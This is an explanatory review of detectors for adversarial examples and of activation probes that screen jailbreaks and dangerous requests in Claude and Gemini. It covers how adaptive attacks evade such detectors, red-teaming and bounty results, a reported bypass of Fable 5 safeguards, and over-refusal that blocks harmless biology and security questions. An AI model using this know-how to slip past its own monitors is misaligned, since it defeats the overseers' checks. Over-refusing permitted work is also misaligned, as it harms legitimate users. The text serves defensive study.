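The two detectors that use activations lost 1 to 11 points. The one that uses only the image did well on BIM, a repeated version of FGSM, but no better than chance on the other attacks. All three had done well on attacks they were trained to detect, so testing only on known attacks would not have revealed this difference.

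*Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (Wójcik, Morawiecki and colleagues, 2020) offers a partial explanation. The team trained an autoencoder on the normal activations of several layers and measured how badly it rebuilt the activations of attacked pictures. FGSM examples looked abnormal from the early layers onwards, while DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD examples looked normal through many layers and stood out mainly near the end. A classifier trained only on FGSM can therefore learn to rely on signs in the early layers that other attacks barely produce.

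Other studies report losses that range from almost nothing to very large:

- A detector in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) trained on FGSM and averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient attacks, most of them close relatives of FGSM.
- Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FeatureLens*, used 51 statistics of the picture and no activations. Accuracy was at least 97.8% on attacks from the training set and between 86.2% and 99.6% on others, so detectors that ignore the network don't always collapse.
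- *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained several detectors on FGSM and PGD examples. On Carlini-Wagner examples, its own method caught all of them and one of the methods it was compared with caught 51%.

Near-perfect transfer can also mean that the test was easy. In *NeuroTrace*, Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues (2026) turn each run of a network into a graph, with active units as nodes and the weights between them as edges, and train a second network to classify the graphs. They trained it on white-box attacks and tested it on black-box ones, then did the reverse, and the AUROC was at least 0.997 every time. But the perturbations could be as large as 0.3 per pixel value, almost ten times the RobustBench bound, and the reported percentages are consistent with a test on only about 30 attacked and 30 clean pictures. The method is also slow, taking 16 to 21 seconds to build one graph for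 a small image classifier. Ben Hmida and colleagues therefore recommend it for audits after an incident, where the stored graph can serve as a record. They did not test it against informed attackers but call such tests a crucial next step.

### Unseen attacks and informed attackers

An unseen attack is a harder test than a known one, but it is still a fixed attack that was not adapted to avoid the features the detector uses.

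Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report all three kinds of test for one detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*. They worked with models like CLIP, which rate how well a picture matches a text. Their detector compares each picture with 70 general descriptions in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. It summarises the ratings in 43 numbers, including how much they change when the picture is slightly shifted or blurred, and a small network uses these numbers to classify the picture. The detector uses the model's outputs rather than examining individual units, but its second stage works the same way as DeClaW's. The table shows the detector's AUROC. The flow attack bends the picture slightly instead of changing pixel values directly.

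| Pictures and attack | Attack in training | Attack new to the detector | Attack aimed at the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.996 | 0.904 | 0.786 |
| CIFAR-10, flow | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.769 |
| STL-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.982 | 0.934 | 0.814 |
| STL-10, flow | 0.995 | 0.923 | 0.841 |

The last column comes from a separate experiment with a slightly different version of the model, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, the AUROC fell by 0.03 to 0.09 when the attack was new and by another 0.08 to 0.20 when the attack was designed to account for the detector. A good score on unseen attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how well a detector will work against an attacker who knows about it.

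The fixed tests do show that attacks leave traces a small classifier can find, often with little extra computing time. The response-profile detector takes about 29 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 for checking the model's confidence, and most of the extra time goes on running the model on shifted and blurred copies. Such a classifier is useful against attackers who reuse published tools and don't know it is there. Like SAEgis, the response-profile detector produces only a score.

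### Moving a detector to a new network

A detector that reads activations depends on a specific network, and companies replace their networks regularly. *Provable Adversarial Detection* trained its detectors on one network and also tested them on a second. Its own method still caught 97% of Carlini-Wagner examples, but the comparison method that had caught 51% on the first network caught only 17% on the second.

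In *GraphRectify* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried to adapt a detector instead of training a new one. The original detector takes activations from four depths of the network, averages them over the picture and converts each set into 128 numbers. It then compares the four sets with one another and computes a score from their values and similarities. When a new network arrives, GraphRectify keeps the comparison and scoring parts and retrains only the conversion. It also corrects each set of numbers using the old network's response to the same picture:

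corrected = new + 0.1 × tanh(R(new, old))

Here "new" and "old" are the 128 numbers from the two networks, and R is a small trained network. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the correction can't change any number by more than 0.1. The drawback is that the old network has to keep running alongside the new one.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained the detectors on PGD examples but tested them with attacks designed to fool the classifier and the detector together, which gives stronger evidence than a fixed test. They used three image datasets, three pairs of networks and between 1% and 100% of the training data for the new network. Reusing the old detector unchanged gave an average AUROC of 0.299, worse than guessing. Training a new detector from scratch gave 0.840, and GraphRectify gave 0.877. The gain was largest when the new network had a different design. For the move from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2,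 a compact network for phones, GraphRectify reached 0.850, compared with 0.781 for training from scratch. With only 1% of the data, training from scratch did better, with 0.789 against 0.764.

These averages are well below the near-perfect figures from most of the fixed tests. At a fixed threshold, GraphRectify classified only 70.8% of inputs correctly as clean or attacked. It too returns only a score and does not change the classifier's label.

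The true figures may be lower still. GraphRectify's AUROC was 0.836 against one-step FGSM, 0.874 against PGD with 20 steps and 0.912 against a related attack with 100 steps. All three attacks aimed to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, so a longer search should find examples that are harder to detect. The longer attacks were easier to detect, probably because they optimized mainly for fooling the classifier, which they did about 90% of the time. An attack that balanced the two goals better would probably evade the detector more often.

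## Second-stage classifiers against informed attackers

The response-profile detector in the previous section still had an AUROC of about 0.8 against an attack designed to account for it. Most second-stage classifiers have done far worse in such tests, including some that their own designers had tried and failed to evade.

### A detector network and its re-test

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a hidden layer of a 32-layer CIFAR-10 classifier. They left the classifier unchanged and trained the detector on every training picture and an attacked copy of it to estimate the probability of an attack. When half the test pictures were attacked, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%. They wanted a detection to prompt a person to step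 in, for instance when a face recognition system checks someone's identity, and they acknowledged that the detector doesn't supply the right label.

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to both networks, who could change each pixel value by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. The detector's accuracy fell nearly to 50%, which is chance level, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the pictures correctly. They then retrained the detector on attacks of this kind, making new ones at every step, and its accuracy stayed above 70%. They suggested that the retraining had left fewer perturbations that fool both networks, or had made them harder for a gradient search to find. In the second case, the retraining would have hidden the gradients, and a better search might lower the detector's accuracy.

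*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, by Carlini and Wagner, re-tested this detector along with nine others. Their copy caught 99% of examples from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% with a false alarm rate of 28%, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector evaded it completely. This required perturbations 34% larger on average than those needed against the undefended classifier, but they were still invisible.

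The attacker didn't need access to the exact detector either. On handwritten digits, examples made against one copy of the detector also evaded a second copy trained on different data 84% of the time, or 98% with somewhat larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner appear to have tested only the version trained on ready-made attacks, so their results don't show how well the retrained version would resist attacks.

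### Why a trained detector has the same weakness

Like a classifier, a detector network turns thousands of input values into a score, and it has adversarial examples for the same reasons. Training it on saved attacks teaches it what those attacks look like, but little about the many other perturbations that would also fool the classifier. An attacker can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and evading the detector adds only one more condition to meet.

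This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that, among the ten methods, the detectors that relied on a second network were the least effective. Two of these detectors took the image itself as input instead of the activations. On handwritten digits, they caught about 98% of Carlini-Wagner examples when the attacker ignored them, and none when the attacker knew about them. The informed attacker needed perturbations only about 10% larger.

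Simpler statistics on the activations had the same problem. One detector measured how typical a picture's last-hidden-layer activations were for its predicted class. On CIFAR-10, attacked pictures looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time, even though the attacker had not tried to disguise them. An attack that pushes a picture well into the wrong class can evidently produce activations quite typical of that class.

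The most resistant of the ten detectors ran the classifier about 30 times with different units switched off at random, and flagged pictures on which the answers varied. It caught 95% of ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10, and still caught 60% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack. They worked out why, changed the attack and succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, the detector would have looked much stronger than it was. The randomness did make the attack harder, since the perturbations on CIFAR-10 had to be about five times as large as for an undefended network, but people still couldn't see them.

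### Detectors that had passed their own tests

Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector of this type in *DLA*, short for Dense-Layer-Analysis. It collects activations from a classifier's dense layers, where every unit takes input from all units in the previous layer, and feeds them to a second, six-layer alarm network. They recommended training a separate alarm network for each known attack and sending flagged inputs to a human expert. They knew about the 2017 re-tests and used Carlini and Wagner's published code to attack their own system with full knowledge of it. They concluded that it "cannot be easily bypassed".

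Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) re-tested it in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, together with three other detectors that nobody had yet broken. One of these, the honeypot defence, trains weak spots into the classifier to attract attackers, then flags inputs whose activations resemble a recorded signature of those weak spots. Another compares the classifier's answer with that of a second classifier, which is given a transformed version of the picture. The third checks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

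The attacker had full access to the classifier and the detector. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier gave a particular wrong label, chosen at random, and the detector, set to a false alarm rate of 5%, raised no alarm. The table gives the percentage of successful attacks.

| Detector | In the original paper | Re-test, ε = 0.01 | Re-test, ε = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot signatures | 2 | 100 | 100 |
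| Dense-Layer-Analysis | at most 13 | 83 | 100 |
| Two classifiers compared | at most 9 | 93 | 100 |
| Neighbouring pixels | 3 | 99 | 100 |

A stricter threshold would not have fixed these detectors. At the larger bound, between 62% and 98% of attacks still succeeded when the detector flagged half of all clean pictures, a false-positive rate that would make it useless in practice. The honeypot detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against plain FGSM, so testing with that attack alone would not have revealed the problem.

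Bryniarski and colleagues attribute the earlier attacks' failures to the difficulty of fooling the classifier and the detector at once. Many informed attacks had produced pictures that looked entirely innocent to the detector but were still classified correctly, or that fooled the classifier but were detected. The designers of Dense-Layer-Analysis and of the honeypot defence confirmed that the new adversarial examples worked. The result for the neighbouring-pixel detector is a little less direct, because Bryniarski and colleagues had to rebuild it and replaced its final stage with a small network.

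The re-tests support Tramèr's suspicion that most of the implausible detection rates he counted came from weak attacks. They also give little reason to trust detectors tested only against fixed attacks, such as DeClaW.

### The dispute over AmI

*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced AmI, a detector for face recognition that has something in common with both of the 2018 proposals. Like masking, it alters activations inside the network, but it uses the result to flag attacks instead of correcting the label. It also selects units because they respond to recognisable parts of a face, whether or not their activations are abnormal. The idea is that the network recognises a genuine photograph by the eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack works through features that mean nothing to people.

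To find the units for the nose, for example, Tao and colleagues did the following:

1. They pasted other people's noses into a photograph and noted the units in each layer whose activations changed by more than the median.
2. They pasted the original nose into photographs of other people and noted the units that changed by no more than the median.
3. They kept the units on both lists.

Ten photographs were enough for this, and the method selected fewer than 20 units per layer for each part of the face. AmI then runs an altered copy of the network in which these units are stronger. It multiplies each of their activations by

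2.15 − e^(−z/β)

where z measures how far the activation lies above the minimum, in standard deviations, and β is a setting that Tao and colleagues fixed at 60 using 100 clean photographs. The copy also weakens other units that are unusually active. If the original network and the copy name different people, AmI rejects the photograph.

Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven kinds of attack, with 100 examples of each. The attacks were fixed, not adapted to the detector. They reported that AmI caught 94% on average, with a false alarm rate of 9.91%. Feature squeezing, an earlier method that compares the network's answers on a photograph and a simplified copy, caught 55%, with a false alarm rate of 23.3%.

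Carlini (2019) responded with *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, whose abstract consists of the word "No". The AmI paper doesn't specify what an attacker may do, so Carlini asked its authors, who gave a perturbation bound of 0.01, about a third of the usual one. He made adversarial examples against the original network alone, aiming each at a random wrong person, and checked whether AmI happened to accept the result. If not, he tried again. This always worked eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, so the detection rate was 0%, below the rate of false alarms.

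If every attempt had the same chance of success, a median of 25 attempts means that about 3% of them got past AmI. A single example made without regard to the defence would therefore fail about 97% of the time, which is consistent with the high detection rates that Tao and colleagues reported. But an attacker who can run AmI privately, as anyone could with the published code, only has to submit the attempt that works. Someone who had to try each version on a live system would set off a couple of dozen alarms first, which the owner might notice. Carlini expected an attack designed around AmI to be much more efficient but didn't build one.

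In *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023) partly defended the method. They objected that Carlini had counted only the examples that AmI missed, and they argued that the outcome depends on β. When they repeated the original tests with β at 60, they got much lower detection rates than Tao and colleagues had published. They could match the published rates only by choosing a different β for nearly every attack. In the table, a patch is a small altered region of the photograph, "glasses" is a patch shaped like spectacle frames, and both attacks come in two versions.

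| Attack | Published detection | Repeated with β = 60 | β that matches the published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97%, 98% | 19%, 40% | 8, 8 |
| Glasses | 85%, 85% | 36%, 44% | 19, 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91% | 66% | 12 |
| BIM | 90% | 61% | 14 |

They inferred that tuning had produced the published results. That is possible, but they could choose a different β for each attack, so it isn't surprising that they could reproduce each figure. A difference in software could also explain the gap. Either way, this finding hurts AmI more than it helps, because someone using AmI can't know which attack is coming and so can't pick the matching β.

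The result against Carlini's attack was more favourable. Ma and colleagues confirmed that AmI missed the examples that Carlini's code produced when β was 60, but found that it caught all of them when β was 5. Lowering β from 60 to 5 raises the formula's multiplier from 1.20 to 1.60 for an activation three standard deviations above the minimum. The copy therefore departs much further from the original network, and because AmI does this in layer after layer, the two are more likely to classify any photograph differently.

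*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025), by two of the same researchers, provides the numbers to check this. It reports what happened to the photographs Carlini's code produced and, despite its title, doesn't propose an improved method. Most of those photographs did not fool the original network.

| Original network and AmI | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
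| Right person, accepted | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right person, flagged | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong person, flagged | 10 | 1,320 |
| Wrong person, accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 4,264 | 6,705 |

With β at 5, AmI caught every successful attack because it flagged almost everything. It rejected 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 photographs that the network had labelled correctly. These photographs were failed attacks, so the false alarm rate on untouched ones might be lower, but it would have to be far lower for the system to be usable. The paper's direct comparison of the two settings, 0% detection against 100%, used only three examples.

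In both replies, the researchers also tested β = 5 on examples made to get past β = 60. Any changed detector will tend to catch some examples that were selected for evading the old version. The researchers didn't repeat Carlini's search against the new setting, which they would have needed to do to show that it resists attack.

Ma and Ye add that AmI's output on the same few photographs varied with the operating system and software framework, and they conclude that it depends too much on such details for practical use. Their claim that AmI was tested only on attacked photographs is mistaken, since Tao and colleagues reported false alarms on two collections of clean faces. Carlini's main conclusion stands, because the replies show that a different setting can change the result, but not that any setting combines few false alarms with resistance to an attacker who knows about AmI.

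### Training the detector against informed attacks

Metzen and colleagues improved their detector by training it on attacks designed to evade it. Signature-Guided Training, from *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), takes the same approach with a much larger second network. The classifier, a ResNet-18, stays fixed. The second network, called the verifier, starts as an exact copy of the classifier and then learns to check its answers.

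The "signatures" are patterns of activation. For each class, the method selects up to 256 late-layer activations that best distinguish real members of the class from pictures altered to look like members. It uses these to make hard training examples, which the classifier gets wrong, which the verifier struggles with, and whose activations resemble those of the wrong class. The verifier then learns to minimise

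error on clean pictures + 1.5 × error on hard examples + 0.5 × difference from the classifier on clean pictures

where "error" means failing to give the original label. Once training is over, the system discards the signatures. For a new picture, it computes

suspicion = 1 − the verifier's probability for the classifier's label

Suppose the classifier labels a picture "dog". If the verifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9, the suspicion is 0.1 and the system accepts the label. If the verifier assigns most of the probability to "cat" and only 0.05 to "dog", the suspicion is 0.95 and the system rejects the picture. Each class has its own suspicion threshold, set so that about 5% of clean pictures exceed it.

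Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested the system on CIFAR-10, on house numbers (SVHN) and on larger photographs (STL-10). The attacker knew both networks and the rejection rule. The table shows percentages for attacks that made the classifier output a wrong label chosen by the attacker. One attack, PGD, changed each pixel value by at most 8/255. The other was a Carlini-Wagner-style attack that kept the total straight-line distance from the original image within 3.0. The accepted and detected shares don't add up to exactly 100 because the accepted share uses the separate class thresholds.

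| Pictures | PGD: detected at 5% false alarms | PGD: accepted | Distance attack: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 38.8 | 57.2 | 95.6 |
| SVHN | 41.7 | 56.9 | 94.5 |
| STL-10 | 46.9 | 51.3 | 37.6 |

More than half of the PGD attacks evaded detection, but four simpler detectors did far worse. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked them in the same way, and each accepted between 97% and 100% of the adversarial examples. One was a basic classifier trained on the network's activations, similar to the 2018 proposal. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it detected none of the attacks on any of the three datasets. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 0.03, meaning it nearly always rated attacked pictures as less suspicious than clean ones.

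Two other attacks with the same per-pixel bound, neither used in training, gave almost the same results as PGD. This is somewhat reassuring, although one ended with the same kind of PGD search and all three attacks used gradients. Testing with a gradient-free attack would help rule out hidden gradients.

The distance attack did much more damage on the small images, probably in good part because its limit of 3.0 is large for images of that size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a distance of 1.74, so a limit of 3.0 allows considerably larger changes than the verifier was trained on. The same change to all 27,648 values of a full-size STL-10 image moves it 5.2, so a distance of 3.0 is well within the verifier's training range.

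The signatures did not help detection. Without them, the share of PGD attacks accepted on CIFAR-10 fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier became less accurate on clean pictures. Detection depended mainly on training against informed attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training in a separate comparison, acceptance of attacks rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

The effective part of the system is therefore a form of adversarial training, applied to the verifier instead of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, the system stops about 43% of successful PGD attacks by refusing to answer. The PGD-trained classifier from 2017 correctly labels 44.04% of images under attack at the same bound. The comparison favours the verifier, because its attackers had to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder than producing any wrong label.

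In return, the original classifier keeps its 93% accuracy on clean pictures, apart from the roughly 5% that are now rejected. The verifier also learns to classify pictures, so a system could try using its label for the rejected ones. The published results include the verifier's accuracy only on clean pictures, which is 85.7% for CIFAR-10.

### The cost of evading a subset scan

Nobody seems to have tested the subset scan itself in this way. Akinwande and colleagues argued, but did not test, that evading their audio version would take too long because the attack would have to cover every group of units that the scan compares. In the layer that worked best on DeepSpeech, that would be 327,680 groups. They also cited an earlier attack on speech recognition that used a simplified substitute for an objective that can't be optimized with gradients. That attack had not produced a transcription of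 the attacker's choice.

The number of groups makes the attack look harder than it is. Only the highest-scoring group affects the alarm, and the defender finds that group quickly for every recording. The layers may not be much of an obstacle either. On one set of DeepSpeech recordings, only one layer gave good detection, so an attacker would mainly have to deal with that one.

Other detectors also use calculations that gradients can't pass through. The one that examines neighbouring pixels sorts the differences between them into whole-number categories, and Bryniarski and colleagues got around this with a smooth approximation. A large set of background data need not slow an attacker much. One detector measured how typical a picture's activations were by comparing them with those of thousands of training pictures, but Carlini and Wagner needed a random sample of only 100 to evade it on handwritten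 digits.

Akinwande and colleagues based their time estimate on the inaudible attack on Lingvo, which ran for up to 5,000 steps. Their attack on DeepSpeech used only 100 steps. An attacker who didn't mind a faint noise could presumably work much faster.

Their suggestion to choose the cap at random is more promising. Randomness gave the best protection of the ten methods re-tested in 2017, although it only made attacks need a larger perturbation and did not prevent them. How much it would add to a subset scan is unknown. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite the 2018 scan in their review of earlier detectors but did not attack it.

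## Classifiers on activations in deployed language models

The detectors described so far were research prototypes, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind now run classifiers on the activations of their commercial language models, Claude and Gemini. These classifiers are meant to detect requests for dangerous help, such as with making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system. They also have to catch jailbreaks, which phrase such requests so that the model answers them despite its training to refuse.

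### When refusing is the right answer

Detection is much closer to defence in deployed language models than in image classification. A system that blocks a request for a nerve agent recipe has already responded correctly, whereas a car that detects a tampered stop sign must still identify the sign. Attackers can try to fool this kind of classifier like any other. Refusing also isn't enough against every attack on a language model. If a model refuses to describe the altered pictures that SAEgis detects, the user still doesn't get the right description.

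In *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations* (2023), Speakman and colleagues used the subset scan to look for false statements. They gave language models 800 statements about cities, 80 of them false, such as one that placed Surrey in Kenya. The background activations came from true statements only. The scan searched for a group of statements that produced unusual activations in the same units.

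In one layer of OPT, a language model from Facebook, the scan flagged about 107 of the 800 statements on average, and 48 of those were false. A classifier trained on 1,739 false statements about other topics found more false statements, about 59, but flagged 180 statements in total. On BERT, an older and smaller model, neither method did much better than picking statements at random.

The scan detected false statements but didn't correct them. For example, you can't work out where Surrey is just from knowing that it isn't a city in Kenya. The researchers suggested that the units the scan returned could guide later retraining of the model, but they didn't try it.

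### How a probe works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes activations for each token in every layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probability of harm is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score z of 2 means 88% and −2 means 12%.

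This is close to the second proposal from 2018, with harmful and harmless conversations in place of attacked and clean pictures. But a probe uses the activations themselves rather than a measure of how unusual they are, so it can detect a harmful request even when the activations it produces are normal.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the probe that Anthropic developed for Claude. It reads every layer and updates its score after each token, so the system can stop an answer partway through. Scoring each token makes training harder, because the labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations start with the same harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the tokens where the probe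 is most confident of harm, so the opening gets little weight.

They also average the score over 16 tokens during training. If one token scores 10 and the other 15 each score −2, the average is −1.25, so a single odd word doesn't get the text flagged.

A probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the 4-billion-parameter version needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

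### Screening everything and checking a few

Anthropic's first system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on artificial conversations based on a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

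The newer system works in two stages. The probe screens every conversation, and when its score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a stronger classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. This classifier reads the request and the answer together. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −4, the final score is −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the conversation continues and the user doesn't notice anything. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

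The table compares the compute that three designs would use on 100,000 hypothetical conversations of equal length, given the escalation rates that Cunningham and colleagues report. One unit is the compute the stronger classifier uses per conversation. The small model uses a third of a unit, and the probe is assumed to use 1/20,000 of a unit.

| Design | First stage | Second stage | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
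| Stronger classifier reads everything | none | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Small model screens, 10% escalated | 33,333 | 10,000 | 43,333 |
| Probe screens, 5.5% escalated | 5 | 5,500 | 5,505 |

Replacing the small model with a probe cuts the system's computation about eightfold, matching the reduction Cunningham and colleagues measured. The second stage accounts for nearly all the remaining computation. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if applied to traffic for Claude Opus 4, a larger model.

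The probe's 5.5% escalation rate comes from a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the full system flagged 0.05% of requests for refusal. Out of 100,000 requests, the probe would escalate 5,500 and the system would refuse 50, so more than 99% of escalations wouldn't lead to a refusal. Refusing everything the probe flagged would cause the false alarm problem described earlier, but escalating a harmless request takes only a little computation.

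Anthropic describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. This somewhat overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs without a probe refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, so the probe's main benefit was using less compute rather than reducing refusals. The 0.05% also includes any requests that were actually harmful, so the rate of false refusals should be lower.

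### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the user's input, which can be up to about a million tokens long. The findings informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini.

A probe that averages its score over all tokens can miss a harmful request in a long input. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 8 each and the other 9,990 tokens, all ordinary code, score −1. The average is −0.99, so the probe misses the request. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe that instead averages over windows of ten tokens, using learned weights to emphasize important tokens, and takes the highest result, which would be 8 in this example.

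The table gives error rates in percent for both kinds of probe and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Harmless long inputs flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
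| Attacks in long inputs missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Attacks reworded by another model missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

The selected probe fixes the problem with long inputs, but taking the maximum score also gives harmless text more chances to be flagged. Another probe that took a maximum flagged 82% of harmless long inputs.

Kramár and colleagues also combined the probe with a language model. The system accepts inputs with low probe scores, flags those with high scores and sends only those in between to the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. In the error total, they weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks because attacks are so rare.

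These are test results, and they don't show how often the probes in Gemini flag real users.

### What outside testers found

On about 7,000 saved conversations from earlier jailbreak attempts, Anthropic's probe alone let through about 1.4% of the attacks, slightly more than the Haiku classifier did. But the attackers had been working against other systems, so they had not adapted their attacks to the probe.

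Cunningham and colleagues therefore also paid outsiders to attack the complete system, a practice called red-teaming. The testers had eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a single method that would get the system to answer all of them. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced more than five answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability but no method that worked on all eight questions.

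The system with the probe had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The older design had 13 in 695,000, a rate that would give about four in 198,000. The two-stage design without a probe had five in 569,000, which would give about two. This is encouraging, but the numbers are too small to show that adding the probe made the system harder to break.

The result also depends on who attacks the system. Participants in the bounty programme didn't find a method that worked on all eight questions for the two-stage design without a probe either, but expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with a lot of effort and automated tools. Attackers can also evade monitors that read activations, and Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence.

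Anthropic has since extended the two-stage design to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which the company released in September, reports tests by three outside groups:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get working attack code for known software flaws. It didn't succeed with Fable 5.1 alone, although in four sessions it obtained such code with the help of a second, weaker model.
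- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon.
- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker on 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two.

Anthropic chose which results from these tests to publish. The tests also cover the whole system, including the model's own training to refuse, so they don't show how much the probe contributed. When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, in June 2026, it reported that a bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours had produced no universal jailbreak, but that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

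### What false refusals cost users

Refusals fall mainly on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. The selected Gemini probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Most people would hardly notice a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000 requests, if refusals were spread evenly, but these users are refused more often.

The launch of Fable 5 showed how much this can affect users. When its classifiers flag a request, the system usually passes it to a less capable model instead of refusing, and notifies the user. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and the classifiers cover more topics.

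Anthropic had set the biology classifier to block almost everything in the field. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?" IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz set off the safeguards with standard cancer terminology.

Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. It aims to block the two most dangerous groups and also blocks much of the third, low-risk group as a safety margin. Requests in that margin are probably harmless, but blocking them makes dangerous requests less likely to get through.

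A reported bypass can widen the margin further. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 after Amazon researchers got around its safeguards and had it identify software flaws. Anthropic suspended the model for all users for more than two weeks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

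Whether these drawbacks are reasonable depends on the alternative. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, argued that without such strict safeguards, users would have had to use the weaker model all the time instead of 5% of the time. That is a fair point for users who rarely trigger the classifiers, but it applies less to biologists, who may get the weaker model for most questions.

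Anthropic eliminated some of the false alarms by rewriting the rules for the biology classifier and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version switched models about 85% less often in tests. Fable 5 could now help with lab results and biology lessons. But it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, which left it unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.
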